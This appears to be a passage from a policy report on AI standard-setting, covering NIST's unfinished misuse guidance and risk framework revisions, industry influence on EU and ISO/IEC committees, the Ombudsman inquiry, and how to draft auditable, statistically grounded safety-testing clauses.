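The second comment period ended on 15 March 2025. In early December 2026, NIST's news list for the body that wrote the guidance included the second draft but no final version. Werner's trade-site report, *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024, updated March 2026), described the guidance as "still an active and current initiative" as of August 2025 but gave no source. NIST has not announced that it abandoned the guidance, but it almost certainly never finished it.

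NIST did finish other documents quickly. When the institute released the first misuse draft in July 2024, NIST also issued final versions of three publications, including the Generative AI Profile, that it had opened for comment less than three months earlier.

The institute published the second draft on 15 January 2025, and five days later President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it. The consultation went ahead anyway. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre then published other guidance, including AI 800-3 on the statistics of model evaluations and AI 800-4 on monitoring AI systems after deployment. The revocation and the new priorities plausibly explain why the draft remains unfinished, but NIST has not given a reason. The draft also had a legal basis apart from the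 order, since the institute had cited the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

Leaving a draft unfinished can do as much harm as deleting its contents. Anyone can still download AI 800-1 and follow it, and a final version would also have been voluntary. But a customer who wants to put the guidance in a contract must choose between two drafts, one with thresholds and one without, and a developer can point out that NIST adopted neither. People who commented in March 2025 have no later version to check for a response. The advice also becomes outdated because nobody revises it as models improve.

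NIST's misuse guidance is most accurately described as unfinished, with no public plan to complete it. Without such a plan, it doesn't count as postponed under the classification used here, and calling it deleted would go too far while the drafts remain online. ISO automatically cancels a project that takes too long, so its members know when a text has failed, but NIST has no comparable deadline.

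On 24 November 2026, the centre opened for comment a first draft on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The January 2025 draft covered uplift studies in its appendix on testing, but NIST has not presented the new document as a replacement. Guidance on measuring uplift would not by itself establish when a developer should withhold a model.

### The order to revise the risk framework

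The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, tasked NIST with revising the AI Risk Management Framework to, in NIST's summary, "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The original framework had gone through workshops and two public drafts, but the White House decided part of the revision's content before any draft of it existed.

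NIST stated on its framework page in June 2026 that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August it still described a new version as in progress on its resource site. More than a year after the instruction, NIST had therefore cut nothing from the published text. Meanwhile, it kept building on the old version, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a new profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

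The list of affected passages has to be provisional until a revised text appears. These are the most exposed:

| Passage in version 1.0 | Subject | Does the instruction cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3, heading | Diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce | Yes, by name |
| Govern 3.1 | Decisions on risk informed by a diverse team | Probably, although the diversity includes disciplines and experience |
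| Map 1.2 | Demographic diversity and broad expertise among those who study a system's context | Probably, at least in part |
| Measure 2.12 | Environmental impact of training and running models | Only if "climate change" covers all environmental effects |
| Executive summary | "Inequitable" outcomes, "equitable" technology and sustainability | Only on a broad reading |
| Measure 2.11 | Fairness and bias | Not named |

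The executive summary never mentions misinformation or climate change. Searching it for the terms in the instruction would turn up almost nothing to delete, but removing every related idea would require rewriting several paragraphs. The Generative AI Profile covers misinformation far more extensively, with many actions on information integrity. NIST's summary of the instruction mentions only the framework, so it is unclear whether the profile would also have to change.

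The administration presents the instruction as a protection of free speech. It argues that federal guidance should not encourage developers to build political positions into AI systems, and that "misinformation" can become a label for opinions officials dislike. The argument is strongest for misinformation, because people disagree about what is false and a government agency is poorly placed to decide.

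The case for deletion is weaker for the passages on teams. Critics of deletion object that the framework recommends diverse teams because they find faults that others miss. In the earlier hiring example, software treated a career break as missing experience. A team in which nobody had taken a break might never have tested for this. NIST could keep much of the benefit by recommending teams with varied experience and disciplines, but simply deleting Govern 3.1 would lose it. The company would still have to obey discrimination law, and Measure 2.11 would still recommend evaluating fairness and bias.

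Critics also worry that the method could damage NIST's reputation. Companies and foreign governments use the framework partly because they regard it as technical advice. If one administration can order subjects removed, later ones can order their own changes, and users may start to read each version as a statement of policy.

### A change of name in every document

The next instruction from the White House affected far more text. In autumn 2026, NIST began to write "super intelligence", or SI, where it had written "artificial intelligence". President Trump had required the change by executive order, according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026), an article on NASA's efforts to comply. His stated reason was that AI has a branding problem, according to *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026). *What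 AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) also has a new title but still lists the risk framework under its old name.

Two versions of NIST's report on adversarial machine learning, which classifies attacks on AI systems and defences against them, show the effect. NIST described the earlier edition as a "Trustworthy and Responsible AI report". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the draft of 9 November, is placed in the "Special Publication 2400" series and refers to "SI systems". Apart from these changes, the summary of the report's purpose begins with the same words. According to NIST's (2026) bulletin, which invited comments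 until 18 December, the draft also has a new index of attacks on agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and focuses more on defending agents.

The agent material is an addition. The new series name drops the words "trustworthy and responsible", but this does not by itself remove any advice. A comparison of the two editions could show hundreds of spurious changes unless the reader first replaces "SI" with "AI" throughout.

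The new term could still cause trouble if read literally. A maker of recruitment software could argue that guidance for "SI systems" does not apply to its product because software that sorts CVs is not a super intelligence. NIST can prevent this with a glossary entry stating that "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing. Both drafts of the misuse guidance took their definition of AI from a federal statute, which an executive order cannot amend.

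The White House may also gain more direct influence over the centre's work. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to the president's science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre. Colleagues could then agree on future changes to guidance in conversation, with no published instruction to compare with the text.

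### Zero drafts

NIST can also influence standards it does not publish by preparing "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public input and offers to standards bodies as starting points. It began a pilot of this approach in 2025 and that year published outlines on documenting datasets and models and on testing AI systems. An outline shows which topics NIST wants a standard to cover, but it comes too early to show whether a particular requirement survived. It is not clear whether any standards body has taken one up.

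If one does, outsiders will have a public version from before the committee began its work, which they lack for nearly every ISO/IEC and European standard. In the imaginary recruitment standard, for example, a reader could have found the minimum of 1,000 test cases in the zero draft and asked the committee why it was gone.

The committee could still rewrite the text, and its discussions would be as confidential as before. NIST's staff would decide which public suggestions went into the zero draft, and they would be subject to the same political instructions as in their other work. If they left out a safeguard, someone on the committee would have to support putting it back.

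## Who takes part and whose comments count

A safeguard missing from a draft is added only if someone asks for it. Anyone can ask NIST, which takes public comments on every draft. In JTC 21 and SC 42, the people best placed to ask are those who can attend meetings over several years, and most of them work for companies.

### Who can speak at each stage

EU standardisation law, Regulation 1025/2012, gives small-business, consumer, environmental and worker interests a right to be represented in European committees. An EU-funded organisation represents each: Small Business Standards (SBS) for small businesses, ANEC for consumers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) for the environment and ETUC for workers. Together they are known as the "Annex III organisations".

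| Who | What they can do in JTC 21 | Vote on drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in working groups | Propose wording, argue for it and deal with comments | No; the group works by consensus |
| National bodies | Comment formally and take positions | Yes |
| Annex III organisations | Send experts and comment | No |
| Commission officials | Observe, advise and review drafts | No, but the Commission can refuse to cite the result |
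| The public | Comment through a national body at the Enquiry | No |

Each national body forms its position in a "mirror committee" of people from its country. Suppose ETUC wants providers of recruitment software to consult workers before release. Its expert can propose a "shall" requirement in the working group. If the group refuses, ETUC needs a national body to take up the request, so it depends on unions having seats in the mirror committees. According to the European Commission, the Annex III organisations consider patchy participation at national level a handicap.

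ISO and IEC do not admit the four organisations automatically. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said that taking part at the international level as well would mean doubling an organisation's resources. Dornier is quoted in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

### What taking part costs

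Most people join through a national body, which charges a membership fee. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. The time required is probably the largest burden. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that combining everyone's feedback while attending the meetings is a full-time job. The quality management draft drew 1,288 comments at its Enquiry. Reading them at five minutes each would take 107 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

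EU grants cover part of this cost. The Commission pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, while SBS received €1.65 million for specific activities. The Commission's evaluation found that EU funding offset most of the organisations' costs. But the grants are for standards on every subject, so only a share goes to work on AI standards.

A multinational can join the national body of each country where it has a branch. Companies have also helped with JTC 21's plenaries. Microsoft hosted the February 2024 plenary at its Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the host country's national body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin.

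### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish JTC 21's membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee. It added others who were identified as members in colleagues' posts or speaker profiles, and found 143 people in all. Several insiders thought the list looked accurate, but Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership. The Commission put the total at more than 200, so the search covered at most about seven in ten members.

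| Affiliation | Identified members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half the company representatives came from European firms, most of which had one person each. US firms supplied nearly a quarter, including four people from Microsoft, four from IBM and two from Amazon. Huawei had four.

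In March 2025, JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent members a newer survey, and the results point the other way. According to the Commission, they show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Two months before the survey, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority.

Consultants may explain much of the gap between the two results. In Corporate Europe Observatory's count, companies have a majority only when consultancies are included. If many consultants called themselves independent in the questionnaire, both results could describe the same committee. Outsiders cannot check the response rate or the definition of "independent", because the answers are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform. Consultants also do not have to declare publicly who is paying them. Until the members' affiliations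 are public, the safest statement is that companies are the largest identified group, and that whether they have a majority depends on how consultants are counted.

The few national bodies that publish their membership give firmer numbers. *Bias baked in* reports that industry makes up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society accounts for 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. On the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 members come from industry, and branches of Philips outnumber civil society organisations.

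Headcounts are a poor measure of how many people do the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the subject in practice and that at most five write the standards.

There is no comparable count for SC 42. The most recent figures that Corporate Europe Observatory found for ISO as a whole date from 2004, when industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. For SC 42, the Observatory could list only some of the people in leading posts. In early 2025 a Huawei vice president chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led working groups. JTC 21's public project overview named the editors of seven ISO/IEC standards, six of whom worked for companies. These posts matter because a working group's leader judges whether the group has reached consensus, and an editor prepares the text.

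SBS, which represents small businesses, leads Working Group 2 of the European committee JTC 21. The group drafted both the quality management and the risk management standards. Small businesses' interests can differ sharply from Microsoft's.

### Expertise and national positions

The Commission defends the large role of industry by arguing that turning a law into technical specifications takes technical knowledge, and that companies are the main users of the result. It called the industry majority a "functional feature" of standards.

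This is a good argument about test methods. A company that tests recruitment software, for example, would be the first to notice that a 5% error limit does not work for small groups. But knowing how to measure a gap between men and women does not qualify anyone to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and the committee also makes that choice or, as in prEN 18228, leaves it to the provider. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a proposal by academics for a "twin track" that would let the Commission preside over drafting. The academics accept that the present system works well for making products compatible and for setting minimum levels of health and safety.

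Defenders of the system also point out that delegates represent their countries. Corporate Europe Observatory confirms that the rules require the head of a national delegation to present the position agreed by its mirror committee. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three delegations, including Ireland's, but under this rule they cannot simply vote as Microsoft prefers.

The rule applies to plenaries and ballots. In the working groups that write the text, experts speak for themselves and their employers. One expert remembered seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier described a milder case, in which an expert from one country defended a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company. Both recollections come from people critical of the process, but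 they are consistent with each other and with the membership lists.

A company can also try to shape several national positions before a ballot. Under CEN's rules, Germany, France and Austria could have blocked the hypothetical standard described earlier. A company active in all three countries' mirror committees would still have to persuade the other members of each, which is harder than filling seats in a working group.

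### What research shows about influence

The best-known evidence on comments comes from US regulation. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared what commenters wanted with how agencies changed their proposed rules, covering more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew with the business share of the comments.

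NIST's process is the closest match, but its guidance is voluntary, so companies may care less about each sentence than they would in a binding rule. As with Avanade's comments on NIST's drafts, a change that matches a request does not prove that the request caused it. Business comments may succeed partly because they contain more usable evidence and wording.

For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about international standard-setting at ISO and IEC. They found that influence depended heavily on learning about proposals early and on having a national system that could combine many companies' views into one position. European countries, which each have one main standards body, had an advantage over the United States, where hundreds of standards organisations compete.

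In AI, large US technology companies can partly avoid that disadvantage by joining European national standards bodies through their branches. A small charity can join the same bodies, but it will rarely hear about a proposal as early as a company that employs the standard's editor.

Research on AI standards has dealt mostly with access. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, consulted experts on JTC 21 and found that most saw "prohibitive barriers" to meaningful participation by civil society. These barriers explain why some requests never reach a working group, but the consultation did not measure what happens to those that do. Repeating the Yackees' method for JTC 21 would require its comments and working drafts, which are confidential. NIST's drafts and comments are public, so researchers could begin with those.

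### Presence, requests and changes

Committee membership, requests for changes and changes to the text each need separate evidence. For most AI standards, only committee membership is public.

| Subject | Who took part | Known request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 as Europe's quality management standard | Large technology companies | Use the international text | JTC 21 wrote its own standard |
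| Consulting workers and others about rights | ETUC | None public | A recommendation in the October 2025 draft |
| Environmental impact | ECOS, mainly as an observer | None public | Two recommendations, possibly deleted later |
| Discrimination and other rights risks | Equinet, the network of equality bodies | None public | Detailed advice in an informative annex |
| Clear requirements for consumers | ANEC, in every working group | Clear requirements | A finished standard, but no wording traced to ANEC |
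| Inclusiveness within JTC 21 | ETUC and SBS | A group on participation | Created in January 2023 |

The first case is the best documented, and the companies lost. An expert who sits on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory of "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001. Other experts objected that the standard did not fit the Act, and the Commission reached the same conclusion. JTC 21 agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where European law required.

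The companies kept some influence. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 also edited the European project, and the European draft reused several passages in adapted form. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no proof.

The same expert said that lobbying by technology companies had often limited ISO/IEC texts to recommendations, because requirements cost industry money. If true, this would be the most direct link between companies and weaker AI standards. But the claim comes from one unnamed source, and the drafting rules and wide range of users of ISO/IEC standards also favour flexible wording.

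The quality management draft includes an example on consulting workers that a union would welcome, but the provision itself is only a recommendation. ETUC may have obtained the example but failed to get a requirement, or another member may have written both the example and the provision. ETUC's newsletter does not show which happened, because JTC 21's task group reviews its contents and ongoing projects are confidential.

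Environmental groups had the weakest position. The Commission told the Ombudsman that one of them, ECOS, seemed to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions. The draft's clause on environmental impact therefore had few obvious defenders, though ECOS might have struggled to protect it even if it had joined, because the Act does not require such a clause.

Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. They may well be right, since one persistent expert can change a sentence that others have not thought about. But no public document seems to trace any requirement in a JTC 21 draft to a union, consumer group or equality body.

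Companies also have an advantage before anyone comments. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on testing can submit it, and commenters later respond to that company's text.

### The court ruling on finished standards

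In 2018 two non-governmental organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused on copyright grounds, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned it in Case C-588/21 P. The Court held that the standards "form part of EU law owing to their legal effects" (quoted in IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law*, 2024), so the public interest in reading them outweighed the commercial interests. CEN-CENELEC stressed in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that the judgment leaves copyright intact. A person who obtains a standard under the ruling may therefore still be unable to republish it.

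The Commission has since accepted that standards become part of EU law once the Official Journal cites them, and that it must disclose those standards. The Official Journal cited EN 18286 in October 2026. On this reasoning, anyone can now ask the Commission for the full text, without buying a copy, and check whether the duties in clause 10.4 of the draft survived.

In late 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the General Court over its decision to release international standards that had become harmonised European ones. They rely on copyright, and selling standards helps pay for their work. The stakes are high because many European standards begin as international ones. Direct adoptions made up 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's, according to a December 2023 CEN-CENELEC report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. Only some of these are harmonised. The main AI Act standards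 are European texts, but the quality management draft contains adapted ISO/IEC passages, so AI standards could raise the same copyright question on a smaller scale.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The ruling covers finished standards and does not settle who may see the drafts, minutes and lists of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory took that question to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, in July 2025. It had four demands:

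- publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards;
- make consultants disclose their clients;
- publish minutes and working documents;
- improve the balance of interests on the committees.

It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025.

In its reply, the Commission argued that the Court's ruling does not cover drafts, because a draft has no legal effect. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, and said that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems and, with them, much of the expertise.

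The last point answers only part of the complaint. CEN and CENELEC could publish each expert's employer without excluding anyone. The commercial argument is also much stronger for withholding drafts, which resemble a product they sell, than for withholding a list of names.

The Commission had earlier told the group that it did not hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. The internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission had written in January 2025 that minutes go onto the platform after each meeting, and it said in its reply to the inquiry that five officials in the responsible unit can open JTC 21's folders there. Its department for digital policy nevertheless told the group, in response to its request, that it did not receive minutes "directly".

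European Ombudsman Anjinho noted in a letter of 30 April 2026 that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. She found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve more of civil society. She also made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies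 more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Ombudsman cleared the Commission, but the finding concerns only the Commission's own conduct. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's remit, so the decision does not establish that their procedures are open enough. The Ombudsman also cannot force the Commission to follow suggestions.

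Publishing members' affiliations would settle the argument over how many work for companies. But to learn whose requests changed a text, outsiders would need to see the comments and the committee's decisions on them.

The Commission has proposed a replacement for Regulation 1025/2012 that could go further than the Ombudsman. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements among the proposal's main elements. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. JTC 21 plans to publish its risk management and cybersecurity standards in early 2027, so new rules will probably come too late to make the drafting of either more open.

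## Writing safety requirements into standards

Suppose the provider of the imaginary recruitment software adds a chat assistant that answers applicants' questions and can look up their files. A national body proposes a safety clause for it: "The system shall be adequately tested for dangerous behaviour." Despite the "shall", nobody can audit this clause, because it doesn't specify which behaviour is dangerous or how much testing is enough. Under the drafting rules, the committee would probably turn it into a duty to define and document a testing procedure. If the national body wants more than that, it has to specify the behaviour and the amount of testing itself.

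### A clause that an auditor can check

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | A disclosure is any output that gives one applicant's personal data to another applicant |
| Test method | The provider shall draw test conversations at random from a documented collection that covers normal use and attempts to extract data |
| Sample size | The provider shall run at least 3,000 independent conversations on each version it intends to release |
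| Limit | A version passes only if no disclosure occurs |
| Consequence | The provider shall not release a version that fails. It shall correct the fault and repeat the test with new conversations |

The definition is narrow, so other dangers need their own clauses. In return, an auditor can check every part against the provider's records.

The limit in the table's clause applies to the test result, so a single disclosure in the required test is enough to fail the version. A clause requiring a failure rate "below 0.1%" would be harder to enforce. If an authority ran 3,000 conversations and found six disclosures, the observed rate would be 0.2%, but the 95% lower bound would be only 0.09%, so the authority could not show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 0.1%. For rare failures the lower bound is often zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026)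 points out.

### How many tests are enough

If the assistant discloses data in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no disclosure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean tests, rounded up to 3,000 in the clause. The method is well established. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to papers from 1934 and 1983.

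| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Disclosures a year at that rate, in 50,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 1,476 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 287 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 50 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

The last column shows why a committee should ask how many people will use a system before choosing a limit. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a busy assistant could expose 50 applicants a year.

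Good systems also often fail under a rule that allows no failures. A version with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a disclosure, and one with a rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance. Allowing one disclosure in 4,750 tests gives the same 95% confidence and raises the 74% to 92%. The provider pays for more tests but is less likely to fail by bad luck.

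Repeated testing creates the opposite problem. A version exactly at the limit passes one run in 20, so a provider that kept testing it unchanged would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 runs. The clause therefore has to require the provider to correct the version before testing it again, and auditors need the records of every run.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Thirty questions reworded a hundred times each may provide little more evidence than 30 tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) adds that test inputs must represent real use and that success must carry over to prompts outside the test.

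Even a perfect test of one behaviour misses failures that nobody thought to define. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the chance of encountering a type of failure not yet seen in testing. The study checked the bound in 1,000 simulated evaluations where the true chance was known, each with 3,000 sessions drawn from a set of 4,961. A simpler classical estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of conversations tested. If six types each appear once in 3,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new type is roughly 6/3,000, or 0.2%. A committee could require providers to report such a figure next to the test result.

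### Which parts would meet resistance

| Part | Likely objection | Fallback that keeps most of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | It counts harmless slips, such as a name that is already public | Exempt data that the applicant has published |
| Test method | Standards should specify performance, and a provider may have a better test | Accept another method that finds at least as many deliberately planted faults |
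| Sample size | Small companies cannot afford it | Provide a shared collection of conversations and allow automatic scoring |
| Limit | No evidence supports 0.1%, and good versions fail by chance | Allow one disclosure in 4,750 tests |
| Consequence | Management decides on releases, and authorities decide what to ban | Allow release with the assistant's access to files switched off |

The objection to the sample size has some merit. If a person needs three minutes to check each conversation, checking 3,000 of them takes 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, for every release. Automatic scoring would cut most of that time, though someone would have to check the scorer.

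The limit and the consequence are the parts of a safety requirement most likely to be cut. The risk management draft has no fixed risk levels, and in its second misuse draft NIST removed both the thresholds and the option to cancel a deployment. Supporters can partly answer the objection to the consequence by pointing out that a standard doesn't ban a release. A provider that releases a failed version can no longer claim to conform to the standard, and anything further depends on the law.

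A proposer should write out the fallbacks in full before the meeting. Otherwise the easiest compromise is to let each provider set its own limit, as happened to the 5% error rate in the earlier example. Linking the clause to the law also helps. Article 9 of the AI Act requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so supporters can list the clause in Annex ZA and argue that a text without any threshold would not cover that requirement.

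### Where the limit can go

| Place | Speed | Force | Revision | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Slow | Binds everyone it covers | Difficult | Public drafts and votes |
| Harmonised standard | Slow | Presumption of conformity, once cited | Usually every five years | One public stage |
| Separate test-method standard | Slow at first | Only through a clause that refers to it | Possible without reopening the main standard | One public stage |
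| Technical specification | Faster | Voluntary, with no presumption at present | ISO/IEC review it within three years | Usually little public access |
| Regulators' guidance | Fast | Advice | Easy, and so is withdrawal | Depends on the regulator |
| Common specification | Potentially fast | Presumption of conformity | The Commission can amend it | Depends on how the Commission consults |

Writing a safety requirement into law gives it the strongest protection against being cut by a standards committee, but later legislators can still weaken it, as they did with the duty on AI literacy. Some laws already contain numerical thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. Both laws define these as risks of materially contributing to the death or serious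 injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) gives the five-year cycle for standards and notes that a committee can start a revision earlier. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act took about three years and five months from the Commission's request to its citation in the Official Journal. Guidance is much quicker, but an agency can easily leave it unfinished, as NIST did with its misuse guidance.

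Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. Under Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity. Providers that use another solution must show that it is at least equivalent, so a common specification has more force than a harmonised standard. The Commission can use this power if the standards bodies miss a deadline or if their standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", but only if it has cited no suitable standard and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable time.

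A blocking minority of national standards bodies cannot remove a limit from a common specification, but the specification's openness depends on the Commission. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, recommends using such specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases and with clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness. KAN, which represents occupational safety interests in German standardisation, published its own critical assessment in 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

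The recruitment clause would be safest if it were split across several documents. The law, or the Commission's request for the standard, could set the tolerable failure rate. The harmonised standard would then contain the duty to test, the pass rule and the consequence of failing, while a separate standard would describe how to build and score the test conversations. The committee could add new attacks every year without reopening the argument about the tolerable failure rate.

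This arrangement depends on how the main standard refers to the test method. If it names a dated edition, providers can keep using an old test until someone amends the reference. If it refers to the latest edition, whoever revises the method can weaken the main requirement without changing the main standard's text.

### The October 2026 reform proposal

The Commission published its proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012 on 6 October 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported the next day. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would:

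- set clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests;
- clarify when common specifications can serve as a fallback;
- let companies use interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is in progress;
- allow wider use of outside technical specifications;
- let other standards organisations contribute to urgent or highly specialised work;
- create free repositories of standards developed under EU law.

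The standards organisations would also have to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. This would do much to settle the dispute over who sits on JTC 21.

Putting a safety limit in an interim document could let companies rely on it years before the full standard was ready. The president of SMEunited, a small-business association, similarly said in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that citing technical specifications could give small companies a presumption of conformity sooner. But an early document may be the least complete, and companies that have built their procedures around it will resist a stricter successor.

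Tighter deadlines may also lead committees to put useful material aside, as JTC 21 did with the catalogue of risks. ANEC supports timely delivery but warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It also wants the Commission to replace the HAS consultants with a permanent, multidisciplinary assessment body, which could help catch missing safeguards before a standard is cited.

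Small-business groups fear fragmentation if the Commission uses common specifications and newly designated organisations as more than a last resort. The rules for common specifications are also unsettled, because an earlier package, Omnibus IV, has a different procedure. Under the version summarised by the European Parliament, Parliament could object to a common specification with a detailed explanation, and the Commission would assess the objection and amend the text if necessary. The Commission's power would last until the revised standardisation law took effect. All of this may change before the October proposal becomes law.

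### The code of practice: published drafts and no ballot

Independent chairs appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with comments from hundreds of participants. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. As with NIST's guidance, national standards bodies had no vote on the wording.

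The chapter on safety and security still changed a good deal. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. By the third draft, the chairs had moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. The final text requires every signatory of the chapter to assess four risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which can include discrimination.

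The number of commitments in the chapter fell from 16 in the third draft to 10, with much of the drop coming from merging. Outside evaluation and protection against retaliation no longer have their own commitments, but both remain in the text, with exceptions for outside evaluation. As in the European risk management draft, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

Anyone can trace these changes in the published drafts, but publishing them did not make the wording clear. More than a year after the final text, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how to interpret a single commitment, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It includes a detailed checklist for the measure that most needs clarifying.

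The code is also weaker than a harmonised standard, because companies can decline to sign it and signatories get no presumption of conformity. The Commission could give it general validity through an implementing act. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman asked how the Commission decides whether to do so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The inquiry also covers possible differences between the code and the Commission's guidelines on the Act.

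### Is measurement too immature for limits?

Critics of numerical limits can cite *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which found no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI (the most capable models). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the use of established risk management methods for these models as still limited.

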